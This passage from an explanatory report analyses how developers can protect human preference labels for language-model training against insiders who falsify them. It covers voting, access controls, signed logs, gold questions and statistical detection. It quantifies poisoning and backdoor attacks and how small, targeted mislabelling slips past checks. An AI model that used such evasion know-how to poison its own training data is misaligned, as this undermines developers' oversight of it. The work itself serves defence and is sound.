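When three labellers vote on each item, one labeller decides the outcome only if the other two disagree. If honest labellers agree 73% of the time, she decides 27% of her 1,200 items, or about 324. With one labeller per item, she would have decided all 400 of her items. The developer has tripled its labelling bill but reduced the number of items she decides by only 19%, because she now labels three times as many.

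Each labeller decides far fewer outcomes if the developer also hires more people. With 750 labellers, each judges 400 items and decides the outcome of about 108. The labelling costs the same, but Tier 1 investigations of the 500 extra people would cost $98,500. Hiring more people limits the damage any one saboteur can do, but it doesn't reduce the expected total damage. If 0.1% of the pool are saboteurs who reverse every label, the expected number of altered outcomes is about 81 with either 250 or 750 people, compared with 100 when each item gets one label.

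The 27% is an average over items that differ widely. As an extreme case, suppose honest labellers always agree on 46% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 54%. Their overall agreement is still 73%. A saboteur cannot change the result on the clear-cut items, because the other two labellers always outvote her, but she decides half of the contested ones.

Real subjects differ in the same way, though less sharply. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports that labellers agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86% of the time on which was less harmful. At those rates, a labeller with 1,200 items would decide 360 comparisons about helpfulness and 168 about harmlessness.

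Majority voting therefore protects well against an insider who calls a dangerous answer safe. It is weaker against one who favours a company's product whenever two answers are about equally good. An honest colleague might reasonably have made any one of those choices, but hundreds of them in the same direction could bias the model.

The developer can get the same result for less money by collecting two labels first and asking a third person only when they disagree, since a third vote cannot change the outcome if the first two match. This takes an average of 2.27 labels per item instead of three. However, the person who breaks the tie decides every disputed item she receives. If one reviewer settled all the disputes, she would control about 27,000 comparisons, more than a quarter of the dataset. The developer should spread disputed items across many labellers and make them look like ordinary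 work, so that nobody knows when her vote is decisive.

### Colluders and people with several accounts

Two colluding labellers have a majority on any item they share. Under random assignment, a given pair among 250 labellers will share only about ten of the 100,000 items. They decide those ten, plus 27% of the items that only one of them sees, for a total of about 650. If the developer used fixed teams, or let people choose their items, the pair could work on the same 1,200 items and decide all of them, which is more than the 800 they would have decided if each item had only one labeller.

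The table applies the same calculation to the earlier case of one person with 40 accounts. It shows roughly how many out of 100,000 comparisons each attacker decides.

| Attacker | One label, 250 accounts | Three labels, 250 accounts | Three labels, 750 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller | 400 | 324 | 108 |
| Two colluders, random assignment | 800 | 650 | 216 |
| Two colluders, always on the same items | 800 | 1,200 | 400 |
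| One person with 40 accounts | 16,000 | 16,000 | 4,700 |

Two extra labels per item provide no net protection against a person who controls 40 of 250 accounts. That person holds two or three of the votes on nearly 7% of items, which cancels out the protection on the others. In this example, an attacker who controls more than about 16% of the labels has more control under majority voting than with a single label per item.

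Collusion is a greater risk among specialists because there are fewer of them. With three labels on each dose comparison instead of one, each of the ten qualified labellers judges 600 comparisons and decides 162, down from 200. Two colluders would share about 133 comparisons and decide about 385, slightly fewer than the 400 they would decide with one label per comparison. Three colluders would decide about 650, up from 600.

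Karger and colleagues say it is impossible to stop a worker starting again under a new account. They were writing about open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anyone could pick up a task. A developer that checks identities can block more of these repeat accounts, but it should still plan for missing some. It can avoid assigning the same item to accounts that share, for example, a supplier, a payment address or a recruiter.

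Suppose three suppliers each provide one of the three labels on every item, and all 40 accounts belong to one supplier. No two of these accounts then label the same item, so they decide about 13,000 comparisons instead of 16,000. This is still far too many, and the rule fails if the same person has accounts with two suppliers.

### How many labels to buy

Much of the research on overlap asks how to correct honest mistakes cheaply. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, start with labellers who are each right with probability p and make independent errors. The majority of three is then right with probability

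p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three labellers are each right 70% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right about 78% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, increasing the number of labellers from three to 11 gains little. If each is right less than half the time, adding labellers makes the result worse. Giving the same item to several labellers therefore cannot correct a mistake that most of them share.

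An extra label can go to an item that already has one or to a new item. Sheng and colleagues compared the two choices by simulating inaccurate labellers on 12 public datasets. When new items were free to obtain, repeated labels were better if labellers were right only 60% of the time and there were already enough examples. Single labels were better in a test where labellers were right 80% of the time and the starting set had only 50 examples. When obtaining a new item cost three times as much as labelling one, five labels per item at 60% accuracy beat single labels on 11 datasets and tied on the other.

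Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that if new items cost almost nothing and workers are good enough, it is best to label as many items as possible, once each. Their method trains a model on the labels, estimates each worker's accuracy from their disagreement with the model, and then gives accurate workers more weight. But it assumes that a worker's error rate doesn't depend on the item. An insider who is careful with everything except doses violates that assumption, so the paper's result is a poor reason to rely on single labels for doses.

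Karger and colleagues asked how to reach a target accuracy with the fewest labels. They assign items to workers at random, with a cap on each worker, and weight the answers by how reliable each worker appears. The quality of the workforce is

q = average of (2p − 1)²,

which is 1 if everyone is always right and 0 if everyone guesses. In the worst case, the number of labels needed per item grows in proportion to 1/q with their method and 1/q² with majority voting. If q halves, their method needs about twice as many labels, while majority voting needs about four times as many.

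In a small test where 28 Mechanical Turk workers judged 50 colour comparisons, the weighted method began to beat majority voting at about eight labels per item. Khetan and colleagues say that projects typically collect three or five. Estimating reliability also matters for finding saboteurs, but the theory assumes that a worker's reliability is the same on every item and does not account for collusion.

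Karger and colleagues showed that choosing each assignment based on earlier answers gives no significant gain in the worst case. Their proof depends on workers being strangers who may never return. A developer with a stable workforce can learn who is reliable, so it may gain more from adapting assignments, but it risks trusting an insider who labels accurately at first to earn that trust.

With preference data, there may also be no correct answer for the majority to find. In the summarisation project, taking the most common choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time on a related set, so there was limited room for improvement. They still usually bought one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons.

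Some later datasets have more people label each item. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref as having 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, two from people with a relevant graduate degree and two from ordinary crowdworkers. HelpSteer2 has three to five labels for each of its 12,000 pairs, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024).

Readers often can't tell how many people labelled each item in a dataset. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined 45 machine-learning papers that used newly commissioned human labels. Six reported several labellers for every item, eight reported only one, and 31 gave no information.

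Asking the same labeller again instead of asking several people saves money, but it does not protect against sabotage. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that it can reduce errors about as well. This may be true of accidental errors, but someone who mislabels on purpose can give the same false answer twice.

### Overlap everywhere or only where it matters

In the illustrative dataset, two extra labels on every comparison would cost $150,000, twice as much as the original labels. Asking for the third label only when the first two disagree would reduce this to about $95,000. But prices vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates that each preference pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70 to label. At those prices, 200,000 extra labels would cost $20,000 to $140,000.

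Adding two labels to each of the 2,000 dose comparisons, and to no others, would cost $10,000 at a specialist's rate of $50 an hour, or about $6,400 if the third label is collected only when the first two disagree. If honest specialists agree about doses 86% of the time, one saboteur among the ten specialists would decide 84 of these comparisons, compared with 200 when each gets a single label. With 30 specialists, she would decide 28. Most developers would do better to spend the money this way than to triple the labels on questions about email style.

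This plan's weakness is that the developer has to guess which subjects an attacker will choose. Work on other subjects still gets only one label, and an insider who notices the pattern will know which work nobody checks. Adding a second label to a random sample of the general work would make the pattern harder to see. The summarisation project did something similar, drawing 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool.

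Another option is to collect extra labels for items that look doubtful. Sheng and colleagues gave every item three labels, then compared ways of choosing which to label again. With labellers who were right 60% of the time, models averaged about 74% accuracy when the extra labels went to all items in turn, and 79% when they went to items where both the existing labels and the model were uncertain. But colluders who give the same false label can make an item look settled, so the developer should also relabel a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed.

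For dangerous subjects, the developer could keep an item only if all three labellers agree. A lone saboteur then can't insert a false label unless both colleagues happen to give it too. But even when everyone is honest, the rule discards about 40% of items if pairs of labellers agree 73% of the time, and 21% if they agree 86% of the time. It also gives each labeller a veto. At 73% agreement, a saboteur who reversed all 600 of her dose labels would remove about 357 comparisons that the developer would otherwise have kept.

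### Requiring agreement across opposed groups

Everyone in a majority may share the same bias, so some systems look for agreement between people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if volunteers who usually disagree rate it favourably, however many favourable ratings it has.

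The algorithm models each rating as

rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's bias × note's bias),

where μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. It estimates all these quantities from the pattern of ratings. Suppose raters with a positive bias like a note and those with a negative bias do not. The product of the two biases fits this pattern, so the note's helpfulness stays low. If both sides like the note, the product can't account for the ratings, and the helpfulness estimate rises. The basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its bias is between −0.5 and 0.5.

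Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings. A typical dataset had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. In most tests, the dishonest raters gave low ratings to notes they thought were helpful and behaved normally otherwise.

When about 12% of raters consistently rated dishonestly, the algorithm published no helpful notes. X's code has a filter that removes raters who match the final decision less than two-thirds of the time. The filter worked while dishonest raters were few, but at about 12% they had shifted the consensus so far that the filter no longer identified them.

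Raters who targeted only notes with a particular bias had to make up a larger share of all raters, about 20%, to suppress every helpful note they targeted. The share of targeted notes that appeared publicly fell from about 20% to 1%, while other notes were largely unaffected. When raters were polarised and chose notes in a biased way, 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the helpful targeted notes. The algorithm was most robust when raters chose notes without regard to bias, which is a further argument for random assignment.

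These attacks hardly changed the share of unhelpful notes that the algorithm published. As with a unanimity rule, raters could block good notes much more easily than they could get bad ones approved, at least when they only marked good notes down. In a training dataset, the equivalent attack would leave too few examples about one subject, and the developer could notice it by comparing how many items on each subject pass the rule.

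The figures come from simulations and are not evidence that anyone has manipulated Community Notes this way. Truong and colleagues also represented each rater's bias as a single number, as the algorithm does, but real disagreements are more complicated. Even so, two dishonest people among ten dose labellers would be 20% of the group, so a developer should not assume that this kind of rule would protect a small group.

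It would also be expensive to copy for ordinary labelling, because the simulated notes averaged 92 ratings each, not three. Even with honest raters and no polarisation, the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of helpful notes. A simpler version would divide labellers into groups that have disagreed with each other in the past and require a majority in each group. This could suit a small set of politically sensitive comparisons, but it would be of little use for questions of fact such as doses.

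### When the minority has a point

An outvoted label is often not a mistake, but majority voting treats it as one. *Diverging Preferences* found clear disagreement about which answer was better on roughly 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, after excluding cases where labellers had only slight preferences. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the average preference may be the wrong target. For text that mainly affects a minority group, it suggests giving more weight to labellers from that group.

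Whether disagreement among labellers is a reason to doubt a label depends on why the developer is asking people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between treating labels as an extension of the designers' own judgement, as evidence, and as an exercise of authority. A specialist's label on a dose is evidence about a fact, so there is good reason to doubt it if two colleagues contradict it. But when a developer asks people how a chatbot should talk about their religion, being outnumbered does not make them wrong.

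The developer can train on the split between labellers instead of the majority vote. If two labellers prefer A and one prefers B, training can count the comparison as two-thirds for A and one-third for B. Sheng and colleagues tested a method of this kind and found that it did at least as well as majority voting when labellers were right 60% of the time, though it had no advantage at 80%.

Keeping the split in labellers' votes, rather than taking the majority, gives up some protection. A labeller who reverses her choices shifts the label of every item she handles by a third, including clear-cut items on which she would have been outvoted. Over 1,200 items, this equals 400 reversed labels, the same as with no overlap and about a quarter more than the 324 outcomes she decides under majority voting. With 750 labellers, it equals 133 reversed labels, compared with 108 outcomes under majority voting.

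Giving a minority group extra weight increases each member's influence. Suppose ten of the 250 labellers belong to the group and the developer gives them half the total weight on comparisons that concern it. Each then has 5% of the weight, over 12 times an equal share. Recruiting another 20 people from the group would reduce this to under 2% and would also represent the group's views better.

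## Controlling access to the labels and keeping a record of changes

Caps and majority votes limit what people can do through the labelling software, but they do not prevent someone from editing the stored dataset directly. In the illustrative project, a labeller supplies 400 of the 100,000 comparisons, while a data engineer who can edit the file could reverse all 100,000 in seconds. The developer therefore has to restrict who can change labels after submission and keep a record that reveals any change.

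### Permissions by role

The permissions below would suit a project like the example. The data engineer stores the labels and prepares them for training, and the supplier's manager runs a team of labellers for an outside company.

| Role | See | Add | Change | Delete | Export | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Her assigned items and her own labels | A label on each assigned item | Her own label, until she submits it | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
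| Reviewer | Items sent for review, without labellers' names | A correction, stored beside the original label | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Bulk edits that someone else proposes |
| Guideline writer | Guidelines and a sample of labelled items | Draft guidelines | Own drafts | Own drafts | Nothing | Another writer's guidelines |
| Data engineer | The whole dataset, without labellers' names | Proposals for bulk edits | Nothing directly | Nothing | Approved versions, to the training system only | Versions that another engineer built |
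| Supplier's manager | Own team's hours, output and error rates | Requests for new accounts | Nothing | Nothing | Pay records | Nothing |

The table is based on two rules from computer security. One is least privilege, giving people only the access their current task requires. A labeller needs to see a prompt and two answers, so the software shows her nothing else. This limits what she knows as well as what she can change, so she has neither the full dataset nor the trained reward model that Wang and colleagues used to select the most effective reversals.

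The other rule, separation of duties, means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. A data engineer can propose a bulk edit, but a reviewer must approve it before it takes effect. A reviewer's correction counts as a second opinion rather than replacing the original label, and another qualified person settles the disagreement. Otherwise the pharmacist who reviews all 2,000 dose comparisons could decide them all.

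A team of three cannot give every task to a different person. The most valuable tasks to separate are editing stored labels and approving those edits, because the edits can affect the whole dataset. People also tend to accumulate permissions when they change jobs. A labeller who becomes a reviewer, for example, should not be able to review her own earlier work.

If the supplier runs the labelling software, it also sets the permissions. The developer can write the table into the contract, but will need records from the supplier to check that the supplier follows it.

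### One label from submission to training

Suppose a pharmacist is about to judge a comparison about doses. She logs in to her own account with a password and a code from her phone. This stops a colleague, and most people who steal her password, from labelling in her name. She could still rent out the account by sharing both the password and the code.

When a labeller chooses an answer, the labelling software creates an entry with the item's number, the answer, the time, the guideline version and a code for her account. It then adds a digital signature calculated from the entry and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the entry has not changed since it was signed. If a data engineer later reverses the stored answer, the signature will no longer match.

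This protection depends on who holds the secret keys. If they are all on the labelling server, its administrator can sign false entries in any labeller's name. Keeping each key on a device that belongs to the labeller prevents this, but the developer then has to supply 250 devices and replace the ones people lose.

The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from three other countries. The guide recommends that the organisation sign the original training data, including human feedback, and that anyone who later revises the data sign the revision.

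The signed entry goes into an append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone overwrite old ones. If the pharmacist's label needs correcting, the correction becomes another entry. To make tampering visible, the software links the entries with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. Changing a single character produces a completely different code. Each entry's code also depends on the one before it:

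code of entry n = hash(contents of entry n, code of entry n − 1).

Altering entry 60,000 of 100,000 therefore changes its code and those of the 40,000 entries that follow. An administrator who controls the log could still hide the change, because a computer can recalculate all those codes in under a second. The developer therefore also needs to copy the latest code regularly to storage that the administrator cannot edit. If the developer does this every evening, the administrator could still rewrite that day's entries undetected, but rewriting earlier ones would produce codes that don't match the copies.

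When the labelling is finished, a data engineer runs a script that reads the log, applies the majority votes and writes the training file. She then calculates a hash of the file to identify that version of the dataset. The hash can reveal later changes to the file, but not changes she made before calculating it, such as reversing some labels. A second engineer should therefore run the same script on the same log and check that the hashes match. This works only if the script gives identical output each time, so any random selection has to use a recorded seed.

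*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the research institute IAPS on secret tampering with AI systems, recommends recording every filter and modification that developers apply to a dataset. If someone later finds poisoned data, investigators can then work out which step introduced it.

Some legitimate changes affect many labels at once. An engineer may need to fix a bug that swapped the two answers, or a guideline writer may need to add a new dose limit. The software should apply these changes only after a second person approves them. The approver should see how many labels would change on each subject and check a random sample. If 50 labels in an edit of 1,000 are false, a sample of 50 will include at least one false label about 93% of the time. If only ten are false, the chance falls to about 40%, and the approver still has to recognise the false label.

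The software also has to add up small edits, or an engineer could avoid approval by changing 1,000 labels one at a time. For a guideline change, the approver can ask people to judge some items under both the old and the new wording. A change that reversed 30% of labels would be expected to alter six in a test on 20 dose comparisons, and a pharmacist could then judge whether the new answers were right. Approval stops an engineer or guideline writer who acts alone, but not one who is working with the approver.

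Just before training, the training system recalculates the file's hash and compares it with the approved one. If they differ, training does not start. The NSA guide describes a similar check on the database's certificate, and recommends aborting the training and auditing the whole database if that check fails. The hash check prevents training on a file that someone swapped after approval, provided they cannot also edit the approved hash. It does not stop an engineer from changing the training code to reverse labels after loading them, so the code needs its own approvals and version records.

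If the pharmacist deliberately marks the more dangerous answer as better, her label passes all these checks, because she used her own account, signed the entry and changed nothing afterwards. The controls then ensure that her false label reaches the model unchanged. But they also prevent her from altering it later to hide what she did, and they record which account it came from.

### Keeping labellers' codes without exposing their names

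The training file should keep the code of every labeller who judged each item, including those who were outvoted. If an export contains only the items and the final labels, nobody can use it to calculate one labeller's share or to train a model without that person's work. If the developer learns that one of the ten dose labellers was dishonest, the codes let it replace only her 200 labels, which would cost $500 at a specialist's rate. Otherwise it might have to replace all 2,000, for $5,000.

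The developer can identify each labeller in the file by a random code instead of a name, and keep the list that links codes to names in a separate system that opens only when two authorised people agree. The code should not be a simple hash of an email address, because an engineer with a list of 250 addresses could hash each one and find the matches almost instantly.

Other details can still identify a labeller. If only one of the ten dose labellers works at night, the label times will identify her. Only the log needs those times, so the training file can omit them. Codes offer less protection to people who write answers, because their writing style can identify them, as Geva and colleagues found.

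Labellers should keep the same code throughout a project so that the developer can compare their work over time. If the developer publishes the dataset, it should issue new codes for each release so that outsiders can't link one person's labels across releases.

The NSA guide recommends removing personal details from data where possible, but it also recommends that people sign their own changes. A developer can do both if the certificate for a labeller's signature contains her code instead of her name. The guide also says that organisations may need to delete old material from an append-only database. If a labeller asks the developer to erase her details, the developer could delete the link between her name and her code and leave the record of changes intact. EU law treats the coded records as personal data as long as the developer keeps that link.

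A supplier can hold the list of names and give the developer only the codes. This protects the labellers' privacy, but the developer cannot tell whether two codes from different suppliers belong to the same person. Someone independent of both suppliers could compare the lists and report only the matches.

### What official guidance asks for

The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists control over labels as a distinct attacker capability in AI 100-2, its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. It says that an attacker may have to falsify the labels on a large percentage of the data to make a model worse overall. A targeted change is easier, because an attacker who controls the labels can insert several mislabelled examples.

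NIST calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". It suggests controlling access, checking the data and recording where the data came from, but only to reduce some of the risk. It also describes attacks on one group of cases, in which the number of poisoned examples depends on the group's size. In the illustrative project, that group might be the 2,000 dose comparisons, not the whole dataset. These passages concern predictive systems such as classifiers, so they are only a rough guide to preference data for a chatbot.

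The order of the safeguards matters too. NIST describes removing poisoned samples and then protecting the dataset with proof of its origin and integrity. If a developer signs a dataset before anyone has checked the labels, the signature will also protect any false labels.

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the joint guide to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guide says that whoever acquires data must protect it from insiders from the moment it enters their systems. Before then, they should check the dataset as far as possible and strongly consider requiring a certificate from the provider. The certificate only states that the data is free from known compromises, so a provider that had not noticed a dishonest labeller could sign it in good faith.

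In its standard for the security of AI systems, EN 304 223, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) requires developers to keep an audit trail for their datasets and manage dataset versions. Developers must also use separate development environments with least privilege, and keep non-public training data within the development and training environments. The standard is dated December 2025, and ETSI announced it on 15 January 2026, according to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes new standard setting baseline cybersecurity requirements*.

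ETSI defines a "data custodian" as anyone who controls permissions for an AI system's data and the integrity of that data. A supplier that runs its own labelling tools would probably fit this definition. Developers must investigate an outside provider before using it, but they only "should" ensure that it follows the ETSI standard, which is weaker than the "shall" that marks a requirement.

More specific European rules are still in draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a proposed cybersecurity standard for AI systems, went to national standards bodies for comment in May. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body, describes another planned standard, on the quality and governance of datasets. James Davenport leads the working group responsible for it. His *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* outlines a June 2025 draft of a data standard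 with a clause called "Poisoned annotations", which refers readers to the cybersecurity rules.

*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, describes a January 2026 meeting about two unfinished projects at the US agency NIST. One adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI, and the other adapts its detailed list of security controls.

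### Why insiders may find less resistance after pretraining

Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less rigorously than pretraining data. Post-training data includes the comparisons and written answers that labellers supply. They argue that companies know outsiders try to plant harmful text on the web but may underestimate insiders. This is plausible, but the report gives no measurements of how thoroughly companies check either kind of data.

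Insiders may also be able to study the filters that remove suspicious data and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend giving different teams different parts of the filtering system, so that few people understand all of it. They acknowledge that this makes people less productive and may make the filters worse. Withholding the filters from labellers is an easier choice, because labellers don't need to see them.

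Filters can fail even if nobody leaks how they work. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model was asked to remove poisoned examples from post-training data. The model failed even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour to expect. If poisoned data can survive such inspection, limiting who can add data and recording who did become even more important.

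The report rates insider attacks as moderately likely, but less likely than attacks by nation-states. This rating covers employees with legitimate access to a company's systems, including executives and the engineers who train models, but not a supplier's labellers. Labellers have far less access than these employees, but there are many more of them. The report recommends extra scrutiny of data from outside sources and gives Scale AI as an example. It says researchers still need to develop ways for suppliers to prove that their data is intact.

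Banerjee and Aarne expect severe legal penalties to deter some employees, but note that US computer crime law has not been tested against someone who corrupts a model using only authorised access. A labeller who gives false answers through her own account would be in a similar position, so the law may deter her less. Banerjee and Aarne consider criminal gangs unlikely attackers because stealing a model or demanding a ransom would pay better.

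Executives are a particular concern because they can often override security controls. The permissions table offers little protection if a senior manager can order an engineer to skip the approval step. Any override should therefore require a second person's agreement and be recorded in the log.

Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of these measures slow people down, which discourages companies from adopting them. For a labelled dataset, the delay can be small. Checking a sample of 50 labels before a bulk edit takes a specialist two and a half hours and costs $125. Setting up the signatures and logs would cost more, but the developer can reuse them in later projects.

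### Three incidents that did not involve labellers

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. The company said its commercial models were unaffected and that online rumours had greatly exaggerated the damage. The intern was not a labeller, and ByteDance did not accuse him of falsifying labels, but the case shows that someone in a junior role could disrupt training with the access the job provided. A hash check on the dataset would not have stopped interference with the training process.

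xAI's case, in May 2025, concerned instructions rather than training data. Its chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt that guides Grok's answers, and had circumvented the company's review process. It promised new checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. A labelling guideline is similar in that a few altered sentences can affect thousands of labels. The software should therefore refuse to publish a guideline until a second person has approved it, since a written policy alone is easy to ignore.

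The 2026 breach at Mercor began outside the company, so it was not an insider attack. Futurism reports that Mercor linked it to an exploit involving LiteLLM, an open-source project. TechCrunch reviewed a sample of the allegedly stolen data, which referred to Slack messages and included videos that appeared to show workers talking to Mercor's AI systems. Meta paused all its work with Mercor while it investigated.

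The incident involved stolen information, and Futurism's account does not mention altered labels. Stolen guidelines or items could still help someone decide which labels to falsify later. An intruder who could also edit a supplier's files might change labels before the customer received them. A customer with signed entries could detect such changes unless the intruder had also obtained the signing keys. A customer that received only the finished file would have to rely on the supplier's investigation.

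## Detecting a labeller who mislabels on purpose

Access controls record which account gave each label, but not whether the labeller believed it was correct. To find a saboteur, the developer has to compare each labeller's labels with known answers, other people's labels, or a trained model's predictions. All three comparisons work well if the saboteur mislabels most of her items, but badly if she mislabels a few carefully chosen ones.

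### Gold questions

A gold question is an item with a known answer, hidden among ordinary work to check a labeller. If she can't tell which items are gold, her score on them estimates her accuracy on the rest of her work.

Suppose the developer in the illustrative example hides 20 gold questions among each labeller's 400 items. A labeller who mislabels 8 items has about a 34% chance of including at least one gold question:

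1 − (380/400 × 379/399 × … × 373/393) ≈ 0.34.

Even then she will probably pass. There is a 94% chance that she mislabels at most one gold question, so she will score at least 95% if she answers the rest correctly. If she mislabels 40 items, the chance that at least one is a gold question rises to about 88%, but her average score is still 90%. An honest labeller who is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of missing at least one of 20 gold questions, so a single wrong answer is very weak evidence of deliberate mislabelling.

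The table compares these figures with the attack experiments, which needed about 212 poisoned comparisons to corrupt a reward model, 850 to plant a backdoor with DPO and 2,100 to plant one through reinforcement learning. It does not account for the few false labels that fall on gold questions and never reach training.

| Items each person mislabels, out of 400 | Chance of including a gold question | Average gold score | People needed for 212 labels | For 850 | For 2,100 |
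|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 98% | 27 | 107 | 263 |
| 40 | 88% | 90% | 6 | 22 | 53 |
| 400 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Three people could supply enough false labels for the DPO attack by reversing every label, but they would fail every gold question. The attackers would need 22 people, nearly 9% of the workforce, to keep their average score on gold questions at 90%. Gold questions therefore make a broad attack much harder to organise, although they rarely expose someone who mislabels only a little.

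Gold questions offer less protection on a narrow subject, where a labeller might see only eight comparisons about one medicine. No experiment has measured how eight false labels would affect a model's answers about that medicine. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one of the eight, the developer would need about 100 gold questions per labeller. These would take up a quarter of the labelling time and cost $18,750 across the project, compared with $3,750 for 20. It would be cheaper to put all 20 of a dose labeller's gold questions among her 200 dose comparisons, which would raise the chance from 34% to 58%.

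The figure of 20 matches a rule of thumb in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), which sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. The rule comes from *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, which studied how to combine people's estimates of quantities such as prices and probabilities. It balances the time spent checking workers against the time left for useful work, and was not designed to catch saboteurs.

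Gold questions are harder to write for preference comparisons than for pictures of cats and dogs, because two honest people may prefer different answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that a good gold question should have an almost certain answer and a format similar to the ordinary items. They used a reward model to choose such questions, which revealed paid workers' behaviour better than a common survey check that tells people which answer to select.

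Their theory also suggests that adding gold questions has diminishing returns. A company pays a bonus to labellers who pass a test on n gold questions, and labellers decide how much effort the bonus is worth. Because they adjust their effort to the test, the company's shortfall from the ideal arrangement shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 20 questions to 80 would reduce it by a factor of about 2.4. However, the theory is about lazy labellers. In its version for preference comparisons, effort ranges from random answers to full commitment, so it doesn't cover someone who works hard to give the wrong answer.

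Gold questions need near-certain answers, so a saboteur who reverses only close calls will never fail one. Majority voting also gives the least protection on close calls.

Labellers may also learn to recognise the questions. If the developer uses the same 20 for everyone, each appears 250 times, and labellers can identify them by comparing what they were shown. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed that colluding workers can exploit the small size of a typical gold set. The developer should draw on a larger pool and retire questions after a few uses. It should also keep the answers from anyone who supplies labels. Two people should check each answer, because a wrong one makes honest labellers look dishonest.

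### Agreement statistics

If several people label the same item, the developer can check them against each other without knowing the right answer. The simplest measure is how often a labeller agrees with her colleagues. Since people sometimes agree by chance, researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

When either answer in a comparison is equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. Correcting for chance matters more when one label is very common. Two people who each mark a random 95% of items "safe" will agree 90.5% of the time, but their kappa will be zero.

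Suppose a second person labels all of one labeller's 400 comparisons, and honest people agree 73% of the time. The labeller's measured agreement will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. If she reverses 40 labels at random, her expected agreement falls by 4.6 points, or about two standard deviations. If all 250 labellers were honest, about five would still score that low by chance. If she reverses only eight labels, her expected agreement falls by 0.9 points, which is too small to notice.

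These figures also assume that honest labellers are equally good, which they were not in the 2020 summarisation study. Detection is harder still when colleagues repeat only some of her comparisons. If they repeat only 40, chance alone moves her agreement rate by about seven points.

Calculating agreement separately for each subject helps expose a targeted attack. Suppose one of the ten dose labellers reverses 20 of her 200 dose labels, and honest specialists agree about doses 86% of the time. Her agreement on doses falls by 7.2 points, or 2.9 standard deviations, while her overall agreement falls by only 3.6 points, or 1.8 standard deviations.

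The developer should also check whether any two labellers agree with each other much more than with everyone else. Colluders who reverse the labels on the same items will raise each other's agreement scores, so their averages may look normal. *Minority Reports* (2025) mentions a 2017 method that identifies adversarial workers by tracking repeated disagreements and removes them once the tasks are complete. Removing them that late can still protect a training dataset, because there is usually time to replace labels before training starts.

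### The Dawid-Skene method

An agreement rate gives every colleague's labels equal weight, however accurate that colleague is. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the true labels and each labeller's error rates together. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes their method as the first model of worker ability.

Ipeirotis (2011) sets out the method in four steps:

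1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Use the guesses to estimate each labeller's error rates.
3. Estimate the true labels again, giving more weight to accurate labellers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo judge the same ten comparisons, choosing the first or second answer in each. Ana and Ben are honest and make one mistake each, while Cleo reverses every label. The developer sees only their choices.

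| Comparisons | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | First | First | Second | First | First (99.7%) |
| 5 to 8 | Second | Second | First | Second | Second (99.7%) |
| 9 | First | Second | Second | Second | First (80%) |
| 10 | First | Second | First | First | Second (80%) |

Ana and Ben each match the majority on nine of the ten comparisons, and Cleo matches it on two, so step 2 gives them accuracies of 90%, 90% and 20%.

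Step 3 turns these accuracies into odds. Ana's and Ben's votes each count 9 to 1 (90% divided by 10%) in favour of the answer they chose. Cleo's vote counts 4 to 1 against her answer, because she appears to be wrong 80% of the time. On comparison 9, Ana and Ben chose different answers, so their votes cancel out. Cleo chose the second answer, so the odds are 4 to 1 that the first is correct, a probability of 80%.

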